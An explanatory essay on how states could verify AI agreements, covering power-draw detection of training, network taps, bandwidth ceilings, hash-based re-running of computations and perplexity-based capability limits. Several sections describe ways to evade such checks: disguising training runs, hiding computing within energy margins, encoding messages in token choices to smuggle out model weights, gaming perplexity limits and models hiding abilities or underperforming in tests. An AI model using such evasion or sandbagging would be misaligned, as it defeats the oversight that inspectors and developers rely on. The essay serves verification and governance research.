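A power meter could help show how much computing a site does and what kind. Readings from a fast meter close to a chip are riskier for the host. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of a model's design. The meter could be limited to reporting the average power each minute for a whole row or building, but the inspector would then learn little more than the electricity supplier already knows.

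Minute averages would show whether a building was busy and whether chips that the host had declared switched off were drawing power, but they would be much less useful for identifying what the chips were doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that at hourly resolution training resembles a large, steady industrial load. The changes that would help identify the kind of work are brief, since a facility's power can fall to 20–25 per cent of its maximum within seconds and recover just as quickly.

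An inspector could also add up the energy and compare it with the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much computing a host could hide from this comparison. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the chip's voltage, the numbers involved and the precision of the arithmetic, all of which the host controls. The gamma-ray monitors on uranium pipes faced a similar ambiguity. The largest amount the host could hide is the smaller of two limits:

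$$\beta = \min\left\{\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}+\frac{\Delta E}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}},\;\; \gamma\,(1-h)\right\}$$

- $\beta$ is the hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the chips could do in the whole period.
- $h$ is the share of the chips' capacity that the declared work uses.
- $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the highest and lowest energy per operation that the declared work might take.
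- $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest energy per operation for the hidden work.
- $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty in the energy for cooling, idling and other overheads.
- $C_{\max}$ is the number of operations the chips could perform in the period.
- $\gamma$ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one's.

Spare energy and spare time both limit hidden work. Suppose the declared work uses half the chips' capacity and could plausibly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation. The host runs it at 1, but the inspector has to allow for 1.5. If hidden operations use 0.5 units each and the overheads are known exactly, the spare energy is enough for hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.5/0.5, or half the chips' capacity. The spare time allows more. On Nvidia's A100 chip, 8-bit integer operations run twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so $\gamma$ can be 2, and the free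 half of the period has room for as many hidden operations as the chips could do in a full period in the declared format.

Using measurements from A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put $\beta$ at 1.16 in the worst case, meaning the host could hide more computing than the chips could do in the whole period at the declared precision. Reaching 1.16 would require the host to exploit every uncertainty at once, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still gave a $\beta$ of at least 0.41. The value falls to 0.059 if the inspector gets every additional form of access the paper considers, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions. Even then, the inspector needs a perfect meter and a separate check that the declared work really ran. An energy total therefore works as a capability limit that protects the host, but without much wider access it is poor evidence about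 the size of a training run.

### How fast a meter must be to recognise training

During training, a data center's power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern, because thousands of chips calculate together, drawing high power, and then exchange gradients, drawing less. Scher and Thiergart cite a report that training Meta's Llama 3.1 model made the data center's power draw fluctuate by tens of megawatts. Inference lacks this pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

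Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the building could pick up this rhythm. They simulated the power of a data center running one main workload, either training or inference, with eight small training jobs in the background. The detector divided each five-minute recording into 16-second pieces and measured how strongly the power varied at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. It then looked for a strong signal whose frequency could drift slowly from one piece to the next. The rhythm can drift because a slow or overheated chip delays every other chip in the run. A simpler test at a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

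The detector that followed the drift caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1 per cent of lawful recordings. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32 per cent, because one second covers about one training step and the high and low phases cancel out. A one-minute average would leave less than 1 per cent of the swing, and one reading a minute is too infrequent to show a one-second rhythm.

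The minute averages that a host would prefer would therefore remove the information the inspector needs. A workable limit lies between those averages and the much faster readings of the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip's power cable. Two readings a second for a whole building is still several million times slower than that probe. The parties would have to specify the meter's electronics as well as its speed, because some meters filter out fast variations before sampling and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of rhythms.

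Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the training run. Diluting it with other work did not help the host, even when the run's share of the load fell to a fifth. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each step hid training in most of the five-minute recordings, and the strongest form of this hid it in 73 per cent. An inspector gets 288 recordings a day, about three of which would trigger false alarms at a lawful site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from all of them. This caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. In a small experiment with a real model, the host also needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result with the disguise.

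These are good results for such a slow meter, but they come from simulated data, and the inference part of the simulation has not been compared with real measurements. A host could also install a battery that charges and discharges in time with the training steps, leaving a flat load at the meter. Data centers may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. The inspector would then have to move the meter between the battery and the chips, or add one on the battery. Some lawful work is also periodic, and servers that process large batches of requests offline may produce a rhythm like that of training.

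The detector may also have searched too narrow a range of rhythms. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each training step of the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 cycles per second, which is below that range. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could search for slower rhythms by analysing longer pieces of the recording.

### Measurements on real chips

Three other experiments used real chips, with sensors much closer to the computing:

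| Experiment | Sensor | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own readings, once a second, on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 chip, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe on one H200 chip, about 200,000 readings a second | All training detected | At least 99.9% detected |

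Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, so their method needs no new sensors. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work, then tested it on types of disguise that were not in its training data. For 5 of the 20 types, it caught fewer than 90 per cent of the runs. The readings contain no weights or training data, but they reach the inspector through software that the host controls, so the host could replay readings from a lawful job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

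Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem with a probe that the inspector would own. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work for five seconds at a time. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference to accuracy, so a host could insist on a much slower probe with almost no loss to the inspector. Their four methods of disguising training slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. The most successful method trained only a small set of added weights and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference. The extra rule is designed to detect the short dip in power that each update causes.

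Kimpson's detector worked much like the neutron benchmark in the INF Treaty. It learned from recordings of the host's permitted work and flagged anything different. Its data included no examples of training, yet it detected all 188 periods of training hidden in a day of inference, typically within three seconds.

The detector is reliable only if the recordings that set its alarm threshold contain no training. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the detector missed every recording of one kind of hidden training and raised no additional alarms. Testing it with a sample of ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training recordings. INF inspectors could have canisters opened to confirm their benchmark, and Scher and Thiergart similarly propose giving AI inspectors temporary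 access to the host's code while the inspectors make the recordings. A limited sensor may therefore require brief access that is far more intrusive than the sensor itself.

False alarms would also multiply across a large site. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The building meter avoids this problem because it produces only one stream of readings.

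### Network taps and speed limits

A tap on the cables between servers could copy model weights, users' requests and the model's replies. The least intrusive version would only count the data passing through. The host could encrypt its traffic and still let the inspector count it, so it would not have to trust the tap with the contents. Counting still carries some risk. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how the timing of encrypted packets can reveal which model is replying and what kind of request it received. Recording only totals over longer periods would reduce that risk.

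Network traffic volume is promising to measure because training produces far more traffic than inference. Scher and Thiergart give the example of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100 chips called pods. In ordinary training, each pod has to send and receive a gradient for every weight at each step. At 2 bytes per gradient, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod running the finished model would process roughly 40,000 tokens a second. At about 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes a second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference.

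Scher and Thiergart use this gap to propose a ceiling on the speed of connections between pods. Researchers have found ways to train with far less communication, by compressing gradients or letting pods work alone for many steps between exchanges. They assume that such methods could cut the data in each exchange by a factor of 100 and make exchanges 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the required speed to about 13 megabytes a second. To make even that kind of training 100 times slower, they suggest a ceiling of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second on connections that normally carry 400 gigabits a second.

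Loading the model into a pod at this speed would take about 75 days, so the pods would occasionally need the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. A host could use the fast period to exchange gradients, but each pod would have to train alone for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, pods worked alone for up to 500 steps, and the results were already worse at that interval for a model with 1.1 billion weights. The host might also smuggle in a radio link. A connection as fast as a 5G phone's could support training across pods, so Scher and Thiergart suggest surrounding each pod with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

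A bandwidth ceiling restricts the host's network instead of the inspector's sensor. Once the network is set to the slow speed, the inspector needs to check only the position of a switch and whether anyone has added cables, so no device has to read the traffic. The host can use the restricted pods only for inference and cannot spread one very large model across several of them, so the ceiling would suit chips that a host has declared for inference alone.

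Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap for hosts that need full speed. It would sit where traffic enters and leaves the data center, on links that typically carry 100 gigabits a second. For each piece of data, it would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

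A passive optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. This assures the host more than inspecting a chip's circuits would, since a host that can check every outgoing message does not need to know what is inside the device. The tap also rewrites unused fields in the data packets and evens out their timing, so that the host cannot hide messages in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The tap makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the building, but does not stop the computing itself.

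### Rules that a coarse sensor can check

The Votkinsk scanner worked as a compromise because it could identify a missile by the length of a rocket stage without exposing the fuel. AI rules differ in how far the quantity they regulate can be measured without exposing secrets.

| Rule | What a coarse sensor could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A site has no more than a declared number of chips | Racks arriving or leaving, and power above the declared level | Chips swapped inside a closed server |
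| Certain chips stay switched off | Whether they draw power | Little, if the inspector has checked every power source |
| Certain chips run models but do not train large ones | The rhythm of training, or the position of a network switch | Training with an expensive disguise or an unusual rhythm |
| A training run stays below a declared size | Total energy, with a wide margin of error | A large amount of hidden computing |
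| A model has passed safety tests or lacks a dangerous ability | Nothing useful | The whole violation |

The analogy with missiles is strong for rules about chips, because inspectors can count racks without seeing the models, just as they can count canisters without seeing the warheads. It is fairly strong for distinguishing training from inference, although the evidence comes from simulations and single chips. For the size of a training run, the analogy holds only if inspectors can also rerun some of the work, which requires handling the host's code and data.

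Cameras, power meters and network taps can't verify rules about the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule that developers, before releasing a model widely, must test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The result depends on the model's weights, so low-detail measurements of the building don't help. An inspector would need an information barrier, as in the plutonium tests.

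Rules on how people use finished models are also hard to verify. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that many newer models activate only some of their parts for each request, so a cluster running one of the most advanced models increasingly resembles one doing routine work. A host could also spread the work over many small sites, none large enough to attract attention. A commentary in Lawfare ranks AI among the harder activities that governments might verify, because of the industry's size, the technology's complexity and the rivalry between states.

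### Limits that age

The Open Skies members kept their 30-centimetre limit for the life of the treaty, partly because tanks and aircraft stay about the same size. The quantities that matter in AI change much faster. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments covered four generations of Nvidia chips. Their A100s had up to 80 gigabytes of memory, while the newer B200 has 192. At 2 bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 810 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640, but one with eight B200s has 1,536. A rule based on eight-chip servers being too small to run such a model would have failed after one generation.

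The speed ceiling could also become outdated. If a new method let developers train with a hundredth of the communication that Scher and Thiergart assumed, the ceiling of 125 kilobytes a second would no longer slow training. The parties could not lower it much, because inference already needs 85 kilobytes a second. They could make room for a lower ceiling by compressing the tokens, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably take less than 1 bit each instead of 17.

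Open Skies offers a partial solution, because its minimum flight heights let cameras improve without a change to the 30-centimetre limit. An AI agreement could similarly define its ceiling as the speed that makes training 100 times slower, and have a joint commission recalculate that speed every year. This calculation would be harder than testing a lens, because the commission would have to know how little communication the best training method needs, and a host that had found a better method would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

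## Devices that report only a verdict on AI computing

An agreement might allow a data center to run only approved AI models. A power meter couldn't check this because, as Kimpson and colleagues showed, very different work can draw the same power. The check would have to examine the computing itself, including the host's confidential model weights, code and customer requests. Plutonium inspectors faced a similar problem, and engineers built devices that measured the secret properties and displayed only yes or no.

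Computing is easier to check than plutonium in that anyone with the same program, inputs and settings can repeat a calculation later on another machine and compare the results. An inspector therefore doesn't have to measure everything as it happens, as long as the host cannot alter its records afterwards.

### From the cable to the verdict

The most detailed design is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes two rival states with the best hackers in the world, where the host tries to break the rules in secret and the other tries to steal the host's technology. Its example rules require approval of every AI system before anyone uses it, even inside the company that made it, and ban uses such as fraud. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training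 run, give too little information to check such rules, so the system has to be able to identify each piece of computing.

It does this with hashes, short codes that change whenever the data change. Nobody can practically recover the data from a hash or find other data that produce the same hash. Once the inspector holds the hash of a record, the host cannot alter the record undetected. An inspector who guesses the data exactly can confirm the guess by hashing it, so a hash hides unpredictable data better than it hides a published file.

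The design works as follows for a single user's request:

1. The request reaches a group of servers through a cable, and the model's reply leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable reads everything that passes.
2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of data packets and calculates a hash for each group. It cannot tell a user's request from a software update.
3. The hashes travel to the inspector over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the host an identical copy, and the host recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
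4. The host keeps the traffic on site, with a list of what each group of hashes contains.
5. Days or years later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a small computing facility inside the data center.
6. The host gives this facility the matching traffic, the model and the settings of the original run.
7. Three separate clusters check that the traffic matches the hashes and run the computation again. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector another and a third party the last. Each cluster also checks the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on the approved list.
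8. The facility releases a result only if all three clusters agree. If they find no problem, it can simply list the hashes they checked. If they find one, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The same method could check training. The host would save the model's weights at intervals and give the inspector a hash of each saved state. The clusters would repeat the training steps from one saved state to test whether they produce the next. Training is harder to monitor with taps, because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. The tap would have to cover either a much larger group of servers or the very fast cables inside it.

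The three clusters handle the host's secrets, so none of them may have any other connection to the outside. Cankaya expects that they could fit into three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a whole data center. The clusters' fast AI chips are too complex for anyone to trust fully. A simple computer that its owner does trust therefore gives the chips the inputs but withholds the recorded result, so that a compromised chip cannot fake a match.

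### How many samples are enough

If a share $p$ of the host's records are false and the inspector checks $k$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 1 per cent of the segments of a training run are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. This holds for a run of any length, provided the sample is a small part of it.

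| False segments | Found with 300 checks | Found with 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost certainly |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

Checks add up over time, so 300 a day for ten days are as good as 3,000 at once. Cankaya considers this a major advantage for the inspector, because a cheating host has to avoid detection every time. But sampling is unlikely to catch a single short violation. If one forbidden request is hidden among a million lawful ones, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

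Shorter segments reduce the extra computing needed for a fixed number of checks, but they require more saved states. If the host divides a training run into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them on each of three clusters adds 0.9 per cent to the computing. With only 1,000 segments, the same number of checks would add 90 per cent. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, 100,000 saved states of 810 gigabytes each would fill 81 petabytes. Cankaya thinks the whole system should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

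*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a way to check individual chip programs instead of a whole stretch of training. Taps inside the cluster would log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, and the inspector would have the host's programs re-run one at a time. According to the paper, however, tapping the connections of single chips would probably be very difficult.

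An inspector's samples cover only traffic that passed a tap, no matter how many the inspector takes. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of a data center would not stop a host from running a secret computation inside and sending out only a short result.

Cankaya proposes an optional defence that tests the servers' memory. The inspector fills the memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen parts of it and times the responses. A server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server would add one or two microseconds. A server that responds promptly has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours, so the inspector could do this only occasionally. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's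 memory from another's.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Re-running a computation doesn't always reproduce it exactly. AI chips round their numbers heavily and add them in an order that can vary. For example, a chip that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which token it chooses. Every later token may then differ too.

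If an inspector accepts small differences, a dishonest host could choose between plausible tokens to encode a hidden message, such as the result of a secret computation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, which would make such messages even easier to hide.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how a thief could smuggle a model's weights out of a company by hiding messages in the model's output. Their scheme re-runs the model with the same random numbers and looks for tokens that rounding cannot explain. They present it as only one part of a company's defences, which detects hidden messages but does not prevent them.

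Cankaya and colleagues estimate from that work that a host could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits without the check. At that rate, a host controlling 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it is far more than the other hidden channels they consider, such as faked hardware failures, which would carry about 1,000 bits a day.

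Repeated checking causes a different problem, since even a small error rate will eventually produce a false alarm. If technical faults spoiled one honest re-run in 1,000, an inspector making 300 checks a day would see at least one false mismatch on about a quarter of days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that an inspector can repeat after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below an agreed level. In trials with four models, the test quickly detected hidden messages from an attacker who did not know the random numbers. An attacker who knew them could sometimes send a few hundredths of a bit per token without being detected in 250 responses. If each response had 1,000 tokens, 0.03 bits per token would add up to less than a kilobyte, which is far too little for a model but enough for several encryption keys.

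The alternative is to make re-runs match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates this for inference without modifying the software that runs the model. Cankaya and colleagues write that a re-run can match bit for bit if it uses the same type of chip, the same software and the same grouping of users' requests, so the host would have to record all of these. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software whose results do not depend on how requests are grouped, apparently with little loss of speed.

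An exact match is a much better basis for a verdict because the parties do not have to agree on how much difference to tolerate. But it is hard to combine with the plan for three independent clusters, since clusters from different suppliers will round numbers differently. The inspector could use the same type of chip as the host and control it with a simple computer of its own, or imitate the host's chip in software, which would probably be slow.

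### Other places to do the checking

Re-running samples is one of several ways to turn secret data into a verdict. An ordinary processor inside the tap could instead analyse the traffic immediately and report only whether it broke a rule. The host would not have to store the records, but both sides would have to trust a programmable device that reads everything. Cankaya prefers taps with fixed circuits and no software. Stored records also let the inspector apply better tests later, so a cheating host would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

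Some chips contain a secure area that keeps data hidden from the rest of the machine. The chip can use a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running there. This process, called attestation, lets an inspector confirm remotely that the chip is running the agreed program. The host reveals very little and needs little extra equipment. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer and the key. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, or even its own.

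An add-on security module would enclose existing chips in a tamper-evident case with a separate processor. It would avoid relying on the AI chip's own security, but both sides would still have to trust the module's processor, and modern chips are very hard to inspect. The modules would also have to be installed on a great many chips or servers.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted machine to see the data. The host would compute a proof that a particular model, whose hash the inspector already holds, turned a hidden input into a particular output. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything else. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. Cankaya treats proofs as a backup that could replace the three clusters when the technology matures.

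| Method | What the inspector receives | What has to be trusted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Hashes, then a match or mismatch | Each side's own cluster, and optical parts that both can inspect | Stored records and three small clusters |
| Deciding inside the tap | A verdict | The tap's processor and software | A new program whenever the rules change |
| Secure area on the chip | A signed hash of the software | The chip's manufacturer | Little, on chips that have the feature |
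| Add-on security module | A verdict or signed record | The module's processor and seals | Modules for every chip or server |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof that anyone can check | The mathematics, and the link between the proof and the real hardware | Very heavy computing |

Nobody has built the whole re-running system, so Cankaya's cost figures are targets, not measurements. A simulation of the tap by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly a 2,500th of the speed of the 100-gigabit links it would have to monitor. The simulation was written in Python, a slow language, and other researchers have already built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Similar taps are in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its trading network.

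These examples make the tap look feasible, but their builders were not trying to keep out a hostile government. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI data centers within a few years with a serious effort. Their scheme would also need special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data center for the secret computations.

### What the verdict would be about

A match shows only that the host did the computing it declared. The agreement also has to say which computing is allowed, in terms a machine can apply. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, because the clusters can compare hashes of the weights. Deciding whether a reply helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" for such questions, but their errors would affect the verdict.

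A limit on how capable a model may be needs a number. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and it usually appears as a logarithm:

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text.
- $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

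If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. The model is then as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction. Developers call the logarithm "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text.

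Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

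Perplexity suits a verdict-only device because the clusters would need only the weights, the test text and a short program, and could report whether the model was past the limit without revealing its score. Developers regard the score as sensitive. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's own figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The test text also needs less protection than most exams, because a host that trained on it would lower its model's perplexity and appear closer to the limit.

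However, the limit would have to be precise. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, reports that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have crossed Pachocki's 0.02-wide window in about 11 months at the old pace, and would cross it in less than seven weeks at the new one. An error of 0.02 in the test could therefore determine whether a developer had to stop. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small.

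Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity per token look lower. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024. If one company splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 14, the natural logarithms of their perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50. The parties could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but differences in training data would still make companies hard to compare.

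Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks. The main one is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability.

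The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

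Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easy it could be to game a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Even if the verdict were a single bit, auditors could need nearly complete access to make sure it was accurate.

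Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first standard that developers could improve, and they think inspectors would probably notice the worst abuses. They note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance. Kaplan would track more things, including a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what the limits are meant to control, but harder for a device to measure. A model's test scores depend on the tools it gets, the time it has and whether it performs to its full ability, so two honest testers could reach different verdicts.

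### Examiners inside the companies

In late 2026, AI companies began to use people for a similar job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

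The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

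An examiner can notice something that nobody thought to ask about, which a device with a fixed question cannot do. But examiners also remember what they see, so the company's protection depends on their discretion and on its right to redact, whereas the output of a verdict-only device can be limited in advance. Agreeing on the output beforehand also helps the inspector, because a company that redacts after reading the findings could be tempted to remove the embarrassing ones. A host that has agreed on a device's output cannot choose which answers to release, although it can still withdraw from the whole arrangement. METR's right to disclose that redactions were made makes selective removal more visible, but does not reveal what was removed.

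The arrangement shows that companies will open their systems to outsiders they consider friendly, such as a nonprofit they invited. It is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors from a rival government, such as China or the United States.

The episode also illustrates a weakness of thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This claim was less certain in the private version of the report. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A device with its threshold at 2 would have given the same answer for 1.97 as for 1.1.

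### Whether a bare verdict would be believed

The objection that nobody can audit a verdict without seeing the evidence is weaker against the re-running design than against the plutonium detectors, which erased their measurements. Here the host keeps the records and the inspector keeps the hashes, so the same clusters or new ones can repeat the check years later. A host that loses or alters a record fails the check, so it has good reason to preserve the records for as long as it wants to stay in the agreement. The design gives no protection against a host that leaves, as Iran did when it removed the monitors at Natanz.

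An error inside the device is harder to find because the people who would normally spot it cannot see the data. The plutonium prototypes at Los Alamos had faults that appeared only in secure mode. Using three clusters helps with random faults, because a broken one will probably disagree with the other two. The clusters would not catch a mistake that all three shared, so Cankaya wants them to have different hardware and as little common code as possible. The inspector could also feed in made-up records with known violations and check that the clusters catch them.

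Disagreements between the clusters could leak some of the host's secrets. The inspector could program its cluster to give a wrong answer when it detected something of interest, and the missing verdict would then reveal one bit of information. The parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating. A handful of bits would reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, but could answer a specific question, such as whether a military customer was using the site.

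The hardest objection is political. A government that accused a rival of breaking a treaty would have to convince allies and its own public, and "no match" is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Cankaya cites the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on successive levels of disclosure, ending in a finding of either a fault or deliberate cheating, but he does not specify what each level would involve.

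The hashes would make such a procedure easier, because a mismatch points to particular records. Experts from both sides could first repeat the computation on different machines, then examine only the disputed traffic together, much as INF inspectors could have one suspicious canister opened. Examining a request and its reply would do the host little harm. Examining a disputed training segment might mean showing the experts the weights, and a host could refuse in order to protect them whether or not it had cheated.
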